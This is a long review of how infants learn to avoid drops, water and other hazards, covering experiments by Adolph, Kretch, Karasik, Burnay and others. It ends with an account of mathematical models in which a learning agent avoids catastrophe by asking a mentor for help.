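Wariness of heights seems to depend on crawling experience, not just age. Adolph (2000), in *Specificity of Learning*, cites a 1984 experiment with infants aged 7.5 to 8.5 months. Among those who had been crawling for about 11 days, 35% avoided the deep side of the visual cliff, compared with 65% of those who had been crawling for about 41 days.

Campos and colleagues' *Early Experience and Emotional Development* (1992) reports that babies who had moved around in wheeled walkers were wary of heights. The researchers also repeatedly tested an infant with an orthopaedic disability, who showed no such wariness for as long as he could not move around by himself.

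Early crawlers may differ from late crawlers in some other way, which these comparisons can't rule out. To address this, in *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights*, Audun Dahl and colleagues randomly assigned babies who could not yet crawl either to drive a powered cart by pulling a joystick or to receive no such training. They then lowered each baby onto the deep and shallow sides of the visual cliff and measured heart rate. Heart rate differed more between the two sides in the babies who had driven the cart. This is strong evidence that moving around causes the change, at least in the body's reaction. The experiment can't show whether these babies would have stopped at an edge, since they could not crawl to one.

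Dahl and colleagues were testing the idea that babies become wary of heights once they rely on vision for balance. When people move forwards, the scene streams past at the edges of their vision, and they use this flow to sense their own movement and stay balanced (visual proprioception). A carried baby gets little chance to learn how the flow relates to movement, because the flow depends on how the adult is holding the baby and where the baby is looking. A baby who crawls or drives learns this and comes to rely on the flow. At a drop-off, the nearest visible surfaces are suddenly far away and most of the flow disappears, so the baby may feel unsteady.

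To measure this reliance, the researchers sat each baby in a small room with sliding side walls and recorded how much the baby swayed when the walls moved. Babies with cart experience swayed more, and this extra sway statistically accounted for the cart's effect on heart rate. In another test, experienced crawlers were more willing to cross the deep side when the corridor had patterned walls, which restore some of the flow, than when the walls were plain white.

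On this account, babies can learn to be wary of drops without ever falling from one. Anderson and colleagues report a weak relation, or none, between earlier falls and avoidance. The useful experience seems to come mostly from moving around on safe ground, where mistakes do little harm. A tendency to feel uneasy when balance is uncertain might be innate, but babies would still need practice before the sight of a cliff triggered it.

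Babies go through a period when they can move but are not yet wary of drops. Mothers say that new crawlers will crawl off beds and even staircases, but start avoiding drops within two to four weeks. Experiments with real drops suggest that the dangerous period often lasts longer.

### Real gaps and drop-offs

In *Specificity of Learning*, Karen Adolph removed the glass and had 19 nine-month-olds try to reach toys across a gap 76 cm deep and up to 90 cm wide, while an experimenter stood by to catch them. Each baby tried both while sitting, by leaning out over the gap, and while crawling. On average, the babies had been able to sit for 104 days but to crawl for only 45.

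Babies differ in how wide a gap they can manage, so Adolph first found each baby's limit in each posture, defined as the widest gap the baby could manage at least two times out of three. The limit averaged 26.6 cm for sitting and 10.1 cm for crawling. At gaps 12 cm wider than the limit, the chance of falling was over 90% in both postures.

The babies judged the gaps well when sitting, falling on only 19% of the risky trials, but they fell on 61% when crawling. Six of them tried to crawl across every gap, including the 90 cm one, although they had been careful when sitting. The experimenter was there in both postures, so trust that the experimenter would catch them can't by itself explain the difference.

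The babies learned very little from falling during the session. Most fussed slightly when they fell, but when Adolph immediately presented the same gap again, they attempted it 88% of the time. The gap experiment was close to the worst case for trial and error, because even a learner who survived the error would probably have repeated it.

Kretch and Adolph (2012), in *Cliff or Step?*, ran a similar test with a drop-off adjustable from 0 to 90 cm in 1 cm steps. They compared 16 experienced crawlers aged 12 months, 17 novice walkers of the same age and 18 experienced walkers aged 18 months. Adults stood on the far side and encouraged the babies with toys and snacks.

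The experienced crawlers went over small drops and refused to crawl over risky ones. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda (2014) report in *The Costs and Benefits of Development* that the crawlers' judgements were accurate to within 1 cm. The novice walkers stepped over the 90 cm edge, a drop greater than their own height, on about half of the trials. The experienced walkers refused to walk over risky drops but sometimes found other ways down, such as backing down feet first.

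Karasik and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 babies and got the same pattern, even when the only encouragement came from the mother. The novice walkers had been walking for only 1.4 months, but they had an average of 3.5 months of crawling experience, compared with 4.3 for the crawlers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The novice walkers therefore went over the edge despite having had nearly as much opportunity as the crawlers to learn about drops.

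### Why a general fear of heights doesn't fit

In Adolph's experiments, babies' caution about drops largely didn't carry over from one posture to another. If that caution came from a fear of heights, from associating drops with falling, or from knowing that bodies need something underneath them, babies should have been wary of a 90 cm drop whether sitting, crawling or standing.

Adolph had found the same thing earlier by following individual babies on an adjustable slope. In their first weeks of crawling, they plunged headfirst down slopes too steep to crawl down. By the end of their crawling period, they slid down these slopes or avoided them. When they began to walk, they tried to walk down slopes they had recently refused to crawl down. They learned no faster as walkers than they had as crawlers. New walkers whom the experimenter placed on hands and knees at the top of a steep slope stood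 up, walked over the edge and fell about half the time.

In Adolph's explanation, babies learn to perceive affordances, the actions that a surface or object allows a particular body with particular skills. To balance, they must keep their body's sway within a certain range. A crawling baby pivots around the wrists and a standing baby around the ankles, and the two postures use different muscles and give different views of the ground. So a baby who has learned how far it is safe to lean while crawling has to learn this again when learning to stand.

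Unlike a fixed rule about height, this kind of learning can adjust to each baby's ability. Among 12-month-old crawlers, the largest safe drop ranged from 6 to 23 cm, and a baby's limit changes with growth and practice. A rule strict enough to protect the weakest crawler would keep the strongest from using ordinary steps. But this advantage doesn't explain why babies lack a cruder rule against drops as high as they are tall. None of them could walk off a 90 cm edge safely, so an innate refusal to do so would have had almost no disadvantage.

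There is evidence that some caution carries over. Carolina Burnay and colleagues found in *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants' Avoidance Behaviour* (2020) that babies who had crawled for longer were more likely to avoid a drop once they could walk. Karasik and colleagues mention a visual cliff study in which novice walkers avoided the drop about as often as experienced crawlers. Driving a powered cart also affected how babies reacted when an experimenter lowered them onto the cliff. Crawling may well teach babies something general about edges, but not enough to keep new walkers from repeatedly stepping off them.

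A baby who has handled stairs safely may therefore not continue to do so. In a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, Adolph recommends paying special attention to safety when new motor skills are emerging.

### Whether infants consider how far they might fall

An adult deciding whether to cross a narrow bridge considers two things, which a simple formula combines:

expected harm = probability of falling × harm if one falls

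The severity of a possible fall is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, because a 20% chance of falling is tolerable at the edge of a kerb but not at the edge of a roof.

Kretch and Adolph tested whether babies take both factors into account. *Toddlers are afraid of falling but not of heights* (Jarrett, 2013) describes how they encouraged 37 babies aged 14 months to walk across bridges of various widths between two platforms 76 cm apart. The width affected how likely a baby was to fall. The drop underneath was either 17 cm, about knee height, or 71 cm, nearly the baby's full height.

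The babies hesitated, felt their way and walked more slowly on narrower bridges, and they refused the narrowest ones. The depth of the drop made no difference. Crawling 11-month-olds behaved similarly. The babies could tell the drops apart, because when they refused a very narrow bridge they would climb down into the shallow drop but not the deep one. They apparently knew which drop they could climb into, but did not treat a fall into the deeper one as worse.

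The comparison covers only two depths, and even the greater is modest by adult standards. Kretch and Adolph suggest testing a wider range, since babies might respond to a much greater height. They also ask how a baby could know that a longer fall means a harder landing. Few babies will have had the falls needed to learn this, and learning it from a very high fall could be fatal. It would therefore help babies to know innately that longer falls are more dangerous, but they show no sign of knowing this at the heights tested.

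### Water

Burnay and colleagues cite an estimate that 32,070 children aged one to four died from unintentional drowning worldwide in 2019, more than in any other age group. In high-income countries, babies under one mostly drown in bathtubs and other water inside the home. From one to four, when children can get to water by themselves, most drownings happen in places such as private pools, ponds and dams.

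To find out whether babies avoid water, Burnay and Rita Cordovil built a platform 75 cm high with a bare drop on one side and a tub full of water on the other. Burnay and colleagues tested 58 crawlers and 44 walkers on it, and followed another 25 babies as they changed from crawling to walking. New crawlers tended to go over either edge, and babies with more crawling experience avoided both. They avoided the water and the bare drop equally. The simplest explanation is that the babies were responding to the edge and were not especially wary of water.

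A second experiment replaced the edge with a gentle 10° slope into water that reached a depth of 75 cm. Of the 77 babies, 62% went in until the water touched their chins, while only 30% of the 102 crawlers and walkers on the platform had fallen into the tub. Experience of crawling and walking made no difference on the slope. That experience seems to have taught the babies to judge whether a surface would support them, and the slope supported them even where it led into deep water.

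Burnay and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. The babies on the platform were Portuguese and those on the slope were from New Zealand, so cultural differences may have contributed to the gap between 30% and 62%. Both experiments also took place in laboratories.

Most drowning research counts deaths and identifies who is at risk and where. It mainly recommends putting barriers around water and supervising children closely, on the assumption that young children can move about but can't recognise the danger. The experiments are consistent with that assumption. They also suggest a possible reason why children aged two to four still drown, although they have had plenty of time to learn to avoid edges. Many of them may wade in where the entry is gradual. Nobody can check this, because drowning statistics don't usually record whether the child entered the water by a slope or a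 drop.

Burnay and colleagues propose designing pools so that babies can perceive the danger more easily, for example by marking the boundary between wet and dry ground with a rough surface or a contrasting colour. These ideas are untested. There is no evidence that babies under one can learn to survive in water, so swimming lessons are not an obvious alternative for them.

### Avoidance, arousal and fear

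Researchers disagree more about whether babies who avoid a drop are afraid of it. Anderson and colleagues describe several signs of emotion in babies with experience of moving around. Their hearts speed up over the deep side of the visual cliff, while younger babies' hearts slow down. They stiffen and resist when someone pushes them towards it from behind. From about 11 months, their faces also show distress.

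Adolph, Kretch and LoBue argue in *Fear of Heights in Infants?* that there is no compelling evidence that infants fear heights, and that babies avoid a drop because they perceive that they can't get down it. LoBue and Adolph (2019), in *Fear in infancy*, extend the argument to snakes, spiders and strangers. The Child & Family Blog's *Fear of spiders, snakes & strangers come from parents, not evolution* (2020) summarises their criteria, under which researchers should call a reaction fear only if it includes a negative emotion and at least one other response, such as avoidance or a faster heartbeat, and grows as the threat grows.

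By that standard, the evidence that babies fear real edges is weak. At an edge, babies spend much of their time peering over and exploring with their hands and feet, usually with happy or neutral faces. Their hearts may race while they are smiling. In the bridge study, their caution didn't increase with the height of the drop. Anderson and colleagues describe reactions that come closer to meeting the criteria, but mostly in babies whom an adult was lowering or pushing onto the cliff. Babies may dislike being pushed towards a drop and still be calm when deciding for themselves whether to go down it.

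A real fear of heights would tend to protect a child in unfamiliar situations, including the first weeks of walking, whereas the ability to judge what one's own body can do protects only a child who has practised.

### Snakes and spiders

Snakes are a better candidate for innate fear than heights in one respect, since babies don't need to learn anything about their own bodies to avoid snakes. In *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, Hoehl and colleagues describe two versions of the evolutionary hypothesis. In the stronger version, people are born afraid of snakes and spiders, and many lose the fear through harmless encounters. In the weaker version, known as preparedness, people are born ready to learn this fear unusually easily.

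Hoehl and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that evolution has contributed to infants' reactions to snakes and spiders. They showed young infants pictures of these animals and of visually matched fish and flowers, and measured the infants' pupils, which widen with arousal. The pupils widened more for snakes than for fish and more for spiders than for flowers. Few infants that young can have had a bad experience with a snake or spider. But in Science Trends' *Creepy And Crawly?*, the researchers say that they can't completely rule out prior experience, and that the result doesn't necessarily imply a full-fledged innate fear. They add that somewhat older children do not seem to actively avoid these animals.

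In a commentary on the study by Hoehl and colleagues, Denzer (2018) objects that they cite no zoological or fossil evidence that spiders and snakes threatened early primates. Denzer also questions whether wider pupils indicate fear. The second objection is more serious, because pupils also widen when people see something interesting or pleasant.

A startle test can help tell fear from interest, because people blink harder at a sudden stimulus when they are already in an unpleasant state. The textbook chapter *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress* describes how Thrasher and LoBue (2016) used one with infants aged six to nine months. The infants watched videos of snakes or elephants while hearing a fearful or a happy voice, and a white screen sometimes interrupted the video without warning. When a snake appeared with a fearful voice, the infants startled faster but less strongly and their heart rates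 were low, which suggests close attention more than fear.

According to the Child & Family Blog, babies notice snakes and spiders quickly, but they also reach out to touch them on a screen and press their faces against the glass of tanks that hold live ones. LoBue and Adolph conclude that fear of these animals depends heavily on learning and context. Noticing the animals quickly could still help a child learn the fear from a parent's reaction, as the preparedness hypothesis would predict. But it would do little to protect a child alone with a snake, who might even move closer.

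### Plants

Infants come closer to showing useful caution on first contact with plants. Many plants have thorns or are poisonous, and a baby who puts everything in their mouth could easily eat a poisonous one. In *Thyme to Touch*, Annie Wertz and Karen Wynn (2014) found that infants as young as eight months were more reluctant to touch plants than other kinds of object.

This reluctance doesn't meet LoBue and Adolph's criteria for fear, since hesitating is not a negative emotion. But it is more useful in practice than the response to snakes, because it keeps the baby's hands away long enough to give an adult time to intervene. It may not be innate, since an eight-month-old may already have heard a parent object when they reached into a flowerpot.

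### The hazards compared

In this table, "strong" means several experiments using different methods agree, and "limited" means the finding comes from only one or two experiments or has an obvious alternative explanation.

| Hazard | Response at first encounter | Effect of experience | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off, when crawling | New crawlers often go over the edge | Avoidance grows over weeks or months, until babies judge drops very accurately | Strong |
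| Drop-off, when walking | Novice walkers step over a 90 cm edge on about half of trials | Experienced walkers refuse risky drops; earlier crawling may help somewhat | Strong for the errors, mixed for the benefit of crawling |
| Greater height under a narrow bridge | Unknown for beginners; no extra caution at 11 to 14 months | Adults take height into account, but nobody knows when this begins | Limited: one study of two heights |
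| Water beyond an edge | New crawlers often fall in | Avoidance grows with crawling, as it does for a dry drop | Moderate: several samples, one research group |
| Water at the end of a gentle slope | Most babies go in up to the chin | None found | Limited: one laboratory study |
| Snakes and spiders | Fast attention and wider pupils, but little avoidance | Some children later become afraid, often after learning from others | Moderate for attention, weak for innate fear |
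| Plants | Reluctance to touch | Unknown | Limited |

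## Learning about danger from other people: caregivers and mentors

Adults can protect babies from dangers the babies don't recognize, such as a drop. They hold babies back, call out to them and react visibly to hazards. A baby could in principle learn from this without getting hurt, but it would have to understand what the adults are reacting to and then change its own behavior. Computer scientists study a similar arrangement in mathematical models, where a learner can consult a more knowledgeable mentor instead of trying an action to see what happens.

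### What infants expect others to do near a drop

A baby who sees someone refuse to jump over a trench can learn about danger from this only if the baby connects the refusal with the trench. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) tested whether infants make this connection. They showed infants a cartoon character that jumped over trenches to reach other characters. Every jump succeeded and looked the same. Only the depth of the trenches varied, and depth matters only if a jump could fail.

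In one experiment, 30 infants aged 13 months watched a character jump over trenches of medium depth. The character then chose between a shallow trench and a deep one, with identical targets on the far sides. The infants looked for an average of 26.5 seconds when it jumped the deep trench and 21.6 seconds when it jumped the shallow one, which suggests that they expected it to make the safer choice. When a hovering star drew their attention to each trench in turn, they looked longer at the shallow one, so a general interest in deep trenches does not explain the result.

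Before the jumps, however, the infants had seen a ball land intact in a shallow trench and shatter in a deep one, so they might have learned during the experiment that deep trenches are bad. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated it with 42 infants aged 12 to 15 months, using a soft ball that squashed on landing and then recovered its shape. The result was the same, although the infants may have disliked the squashing too.

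Another 32 infants aged 13 months saw the character jump a shallow trench but refuse a medium one to reach one target, and jump a medium trench but refuse a deep one to reach another. The trenches then disappeared. The infants looked longer if the character went to the target for which it had risked less. The infants seem to have judged how much the character wanted each target by how much danger it accepted to reach it.

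The researchers also gave these tasks to 102 infants aged 10 months, who did not succeed consistently. These infants showed no sign of judging what the character wanted, and they expected the safer jump in the laboratory but not online. Liu and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to danger emerges or strengthens around the first birthday. Many infants start walking at about that age, so they may learn about danger from their own unsteady steps or from how their caregivers react. The evidence for an age difference is mixed, because older and younger infants differed significantly when the character chose between trenches (p = 0.015) but not when it chose between targets (p = 0.42).

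There are two ways to describe what the one-year-olds might be computing. They might treat danger as an unpleasant property of an action, like effort:

value = reward − effort − danger

Or they might consider each possible result of the action, including a fall, and weight it by its probability:

value = Σ (probability of result × reward of result) − effort

The experiments can't show whether infants imagine what might happen or only attach a penalty to deep trenches. Infants who imagine possible results could recognise a new hazard that way, whereas those who only attach a penalty to deep trenches would have to learn about other hazards separately.

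These results are surprising given the bridge experiment by Kretch and Adolph, in which 14-month-olds were no more careful above a deep drop than above a shallow one. Infants of about the same age apparently expect a cartoon character to consider depth but don't consider it themselves. Walking may take up too much of their attention, or the drops under the bridges may not have differed enough. Either way, an infant's expectations about other people's safety are poor evidence of how the infant will behave.

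### Whether infants prefer helpful people

A learner also needs to know whose advice to trust. A well-known series of experiments seemed to show that babies can tell helpful characters from unhelpful ones before they can talk. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the original 2007 experiment. A puppet tried and failed to climb a hill, then one character bumped it up the hill and another bumped it down. Infants of 6 and 10 months tended to reach for the helper afterwards. In a 2011 version with a puppet trying to open a box, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper.

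Other laboratories have had trouble repeating these results. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice failed to replicate the box experiment. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with animated characters and detailed advice from Hamlin. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper.

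The largest test came from ManyBabies, a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same infant experiment. For its fourth project, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants with the hill display. The analysis included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Only 49.34% preferred the helper. In a comparison condition where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance. A sample of this size would almost certainly have revealed a preference as strong as 75%.

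Critics had already disputed what the original hill result meant, arguing that infants just liked whichever character they associated with the climber's bouncing. Hamlin replied with experiments that set bouncing against a social cue, and concluded that infants prefer helpers when the climber looks towards its goal. This dispute matters less if infants don't reliably prefer the helper in the first place.

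Infants may still prefer helpers in other displays. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) reports three online experiments with 141 infants, in which a puppet lost its ball and other puppets either returned it or took it away. The infants looked more at puppets that always helped than at puppets that always hindered. The paper also cites meta-analyses that find an overall preference for helpers even when they include the failed replications. Meta-analyses can exaggerate an effect if researchers publish successes more often than failures, so the ManyBabies result probably deserves more weight for the hill display.

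Even if the preference is real, it seems easy to disrupt. When a puppet acted out of character one time in five, the infants' preference became uncertain if the exception came last and disappeared if it came first. Real people are rarely as consistent as puppets, so a baby could not rely on this preference to choose whose guidance to follow. But a baby at the top of a staircase seldom has to choose, because the adult nearby is usually a parent.

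### Infants and neural networks on the same tasks

Machines that learn by watching people also need to work out what those people want. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) introduced violation-of-expectation tests of this ability, in which simple animated shapes move around a grid.

In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues gave the tests to 11-month-olds in 288 sessions covering six tasks. They also tested three neural networks trained on thousands of videos of similar characters, again measuring surprise by prediction error.

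The infants and the networks differed most clearly on goals. The character repeatedly moved to one of two objects, which stayed in roughly the same places, and then the objects swapped places. The infants looked longer when the character went to the other object (p = 0.049), as if they had expected it to go to its usual one. The networks' measured surprise was higher when the character went to its usual object, because that meant going to a new place. A learner with the networks' bias might watch an adult avoid a hot pan and learn to avoid that part of the kitchen instead of the pan.

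Infants and networks both showed surprise when a character that had taken efficient routes made a needless detour (p = 0.008 for the infants). They seemed to differ when the character had made needless detours from the start. The networks predicted more detours, whereas the infants looked slightly, but not significantly, longer at a detour than at an efficient route. The infants were not surprised by some unexpected outcomes, such as a character fetching a key it no longer needed. Across all six tasks together, they did not look significantly longer at unexpected outcomes.

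The networks' failures also don't apply to every machine. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) presents a statistical model that explicitly infers each agent's goals. The model's designers built in much of what the three networks had to learn from the videos. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) mentions later attempts with transformers, the type of network behind language models.

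### A mother's face at the visual cliff

Infants who are unsure how to respond to something may look at another person's reaction and use it as a guide. Psychologists call this social referencing, and the best-known demonstration is a 1985 experiment on the visual cliff. Mothers of 12-month-old crawlers stood on the far side of an apparent 30 cm drop and held either a happy or a fearful expression. As Karasik and colleagues recount, 74% of infants crossed when their mother looked happy, and none crossed when she looked fearful.

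In this experiment, mentioned earlier, 11 of the 17 infants who saw a fearful face moved onto the glass before retreating. At a real edge, they would have fallen as soon as they put weight on their hands beyond it. The experimenters counted them as avoiding the cliff because they never reached their mothers, which makes the mothers' expressions look more protective than they were.

The experiment has other weaknesses as a test of advice. Most of the infants did not look at their mothers before crossing. The mothers had to stay silent and hold a fixed expression, which may have upset the infants and may explain why about 40% dropped out in each condition. A later experiment found that mothers' voices are especially important.

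Infants in early trials paused at a 30 cm drop and looked at their mothers, so the researchers judged it ambiguous and chose that height. But most 12-month-old crawlers can't manage a real drop of 30 cm, and they avoid one even without advice, so much of the uncertainty probably came from the glass over the drop.

### Advice at a real edge

To test when infants follow advice, Adolph and colleagues first measured the steepest slope each baby could manage. Each mother then encouraged her baby on some trials and discouraged the baby on others. Experienced walkers aged 18 months followed their mothers' advice only on slopes at the limit of their ability. They walked down easy slopes even when their mothers told them not to, and refused steep ones even when their mothers urged them on.

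These toddlers also deferred to their mothers on much shallower slopes when the researchers put them in shoes with slippery Teflon soles. They evidently noticed that they could no longer trust their usual judgement. Experienced 12-month-old crawlers were more cautious. They refused slopes at or beyond their limit whatever their mothers did, and followed their mothers' advice only on safe ones.

Karasik and colleagues then tested this on the adjustable drop-off, with 11 experienced crawlers, 10 novice walkers and 9 experienced walkers. The largest drop a baby could manage averaged 12 cm for the crawlers, 5.4 cm for the novice walkers and 16.1 cm for the experienced walkers. Each baby then faced five drops: 1 cm, 6 cm smaller than the baby's limit, the limit itself, 6 cm larger than the limit, and 90 cm. The mothers could use their faces, voices and gestures freely, but had no toys or snacks.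 An experimenter caught any baby who fell.

The experienced infants rarely went over the risky drops, whatever their mothers said. The novice walkers did so often, as they had on the slopes:

| How often novice walkers tried to walk down | Mother encouraged | Mother discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Drop 6 cm beyond the baby's limit | 55% of trials | 64% of trials |
| Drop of 90 cm | 45% of trials | 30% of trials |
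| Slope of 50° (earlier experiment) | 75% of trials | More than 50% of trials |

The difference between 55% and 64% was not statistically significant, so there is no reason to think that warnings made the babies bolder. At 90 cm, discouragement did reduce attempts, but only by about a third.

All three groups of babies hesitated almost twice as long when their mothers discouraged them, including at drops they then went down. The novice walkers therefore seem to have noticed the warning, though they often stepped off anyway.

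Advice therefore helped least when babies needed it most. Experienced infants already avoided the dangerous drops, and advice affected them mainly at drops they had a good chance of managing. Novice walkers couldn't judge the drops for themselves, but they used advice inconsistently. Karasik and colleagues suggest that novice walkers don't recognise that they don't know what to do. The toddlers in Teflon shoes did recognise this and turned to their mothers for help.

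The experiment may underestimate how useful warnings are at home. Experimenters told the mothers to ignore the size of the drop, so they forbade harmless 1 cm steps and beckoned their babies off 90 cm cliffs. A baby might sensibly learn to discount such advice, although each one received only about 13 of these trials. The percentages are also imprecise because there were ten novice walkers and one or two trials per condition.

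The mothers' advice wasn't very informative either. On most trials, they said things like "Come on" or "No, stop", and they never suggested backing down feet first. The experienced walkers often found other ways down for themselves, using them on 48% of all trials, compared with 11% for the novice walkers. When their mothers discouraged them, they tended to stay where they were instead. Nobody has tested whether telling or showing novice walkers a safer way down would work better than forbidding them to walk.

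### Learning from someone else's surprise

A person's reaction can also give an infant information about something the infant has not seen. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Wu, Merrick and Gweon (2024) tested this with 156 infants aged 12 to 18 months. An experimenter showed each infant a box of balls, 95% of one colour and 5% of another, and appeared to draw one without looking and drop it into a small container. She then peeked into the container and looked either surprised or mildly pleased before showing the infant the ball.

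When she had not shown surprise, the infants looked longer at a ball of the rare colour than at one of the common colour, as in earlier experiments. When she had shown surprise, this difference disappeared or reversed. The infants had apparently taken her surprise to mean that the ball was probably the rare one, and changed their expectation before seeing it. She could not have given them any other clue, because a second cover inside the container hid the ball from her too.

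In principle, this ability would let a child learn from an adult's near miss. If a father steps onto a familiar-looking path and recoils, his child could infer that the path isn't what it seemed. But his surprise shows only that the usual expectation is wrong. The infants in this experiment had just one alternative to consider, the other colour, whereas a child who sees an adult recoil may not know whether the problem is ice, a wasp or a loose board. The balls were also harmless, so the experiment can't show whether infants would act on such a signal at the edge of a drop.

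### A mathematical model of asking for help

Computer scientists can prove what a learner would gain from a mentor under given assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that faces T situations in a row. In each situation x, it either takes an action a itself or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability μ(x, a) of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities:

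μ(x₁, a₁) × μ(x₂, a₂) × … × μ(x_T, a_T)

Most theories of learning instead add up the rewards from each step and require only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero. This requirement allows any single mistake, however bad. A small average loss can also mean a large total risk, as in the earlier example of a 1% risk per step.

The authors therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, and want total regret to approach zero as T grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

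The agent never observes the probabilities themselves. This is realistic, since a person who crosses a road safely doesn't find out how likely an accident was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply them to new situations. The paper calls its assumption about this local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any similar situation x′,

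|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a constant. In words, advice for a similar situation is nearly as safe as advice for this one, and it becomes less reliable as the situations become less alike.

### When advice is not enough

These assumptions do not guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks its mentor on a shrinking share of steps, there are cases in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. In these cases, the agent's regret approaches 1, the worst possible value.

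Suppose, for example, that each situation is a number between 0 and 1, that there are two possible actions, and that L is 1. The range has 10,000 equal sections, and a separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and riskiest in the middle, where it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Because the risk changes gradually, local generalization holds.

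Now let the agent face a million random situations and ask about 1,000 of them. It learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so its chance of survival is roughly

e^(−450,000 / 40,000) ≈ 0.00001

Each mistake is nearly harmless, but there are far too many. In the general proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T.

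The mentor in this example follows a policy with no pattern, so the learner can't use an answer from one section to predict the answer in the next. The paper's positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. For example, a mentor might approve every drop below a certain height and forbid every drop above it, and the learner could narrow down that height with a few questions. Formally, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension when the situations are sufficiently spread out. Both are standard measures of how complicated the patterns in a class of policies can be.

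With such a class, the agent can combine two procedures. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random on a small share of steps, and lowers the weights of policies that turn out to be wrong. This limits the number of mistakes. Before acting, it also checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and asks the mentor if not. Local generalization limits the harm from each mistake. With suitable settings, the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero.

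### Errors with lasting consequences

That model rewards only survival, so an agent could succeed in it by being safe but useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment that is never reset and where actions can have permanent effects.

An agent can't guarantee this without help. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent has two actions. One leads to permanently high reward (Heaven) and the other to permanently low reward (Hell), and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. Trying either action risks Hell, and avoiding it risks missing Heaven. Some theories avoid this difficulty by evaluating an agent only from its current state, so every action counts as optimal once the agent is in a trap. The paper instead compares the agent's total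 reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so the reward an agent loses by entering Hell counts against it.

The rule for asking is much the same as before. A default learning method proposes an action. The agent takes it if the mentor has recommended that action in a situation within distance ε of the present one. Otherwise, the agent treats the situation as unfamiliar for that action, asks the mentor, and does what the mentor would do. A smaller ε makes mistakes less harmful but requires more questions.

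The proof then connects safety with reward. An irreversible mistake can lose the agent at most the reward from the remaining steps, so its total loss is at most about T times its expected amount of irreversible damage. That damage approaches zero as T grows, so the average loss per step does too. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets.

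The agent might still ask very often. The bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If we ignore constant factors, an agent facing a million steps would ask about 32,000 times with one dimension, 530,000 times with ten and 930,000 times with a hundred. A camera image has many thousands of dimensions, although a good summary of it may have far fewer.

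The guarantee also requires the agent to measure similarity perfectly, and the paper describes reliable detection of unfamiliar situations as a major open problem. The mentor has to be available at every step, and the agent is only about as safe as its mentor. The mentor can be a person or, as in some later experiments, a language model.

The agent in these proofs starts with no knowledge of its environment. The researchers expect that an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks its mentor, because it would no longer have to ask about every kind of situation. Prior knowledge and a mentor would then complement each other, provided the agent could tell where its data stopped being relevant.

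### Whether infants meet the assumptions

Experienced infants behave somewhat like the agent in these models. On a familiar slope, the toddlers relied more on their mothers when Teflon shoes made their footing unfamiliar. But the infants took advice when they were unsure whether they could get down, whereas the agent asks when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. A toddler can still be unsure about a familiar slope if it is at the limit of their ability.

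Novice walkers don't fit the models nearly as well. When an agent that learned about edges while crawling begins to walk, it could reasonably treat walking as similar to crawling and apply its old caution, or treat walking as different and ask for help. Novice walkers often do neither. They go over edges they would have refused as crawlers, and they don't reliably follow a warning when they get one.

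The models also assume that the agent always does what the mentor shows it, but the novice walkers went over the 90 cm edge on 30% of the trials in which their mothers told them not to. A mentor in the models would demonstrate backing down, whereas the mothers mostly told the walkers to stop, which rules out one action without identifying a safe one.

Human caregivers have one advantage over these mentors, who respond only when the agent asks. A parent can notice an unfamiliar danger that the baby has missed, call out unprompted, and pick the baby up if that fails. The baby then doesn't need to detect unfamiliar situations, but the adult has to be watching. If the baby is new to walking and near a real drop, the adult probably also has to be close enough to catch the baby, as the experimenter was.

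## Making errors cheap: infant falls, supervision and simulation

An adult who catches a falling baby makes the mistake harmless but teaches the baby little about the drop. With enough such protection, a learner can keep making errors without knowing which ones are dangerous.

Learning to walk depends on falls doing little harm. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* reports that infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour of free play. If each fall carried a 1% risk of death, an infant would have about an even chance of surviving four hours of play.

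### How infants fall

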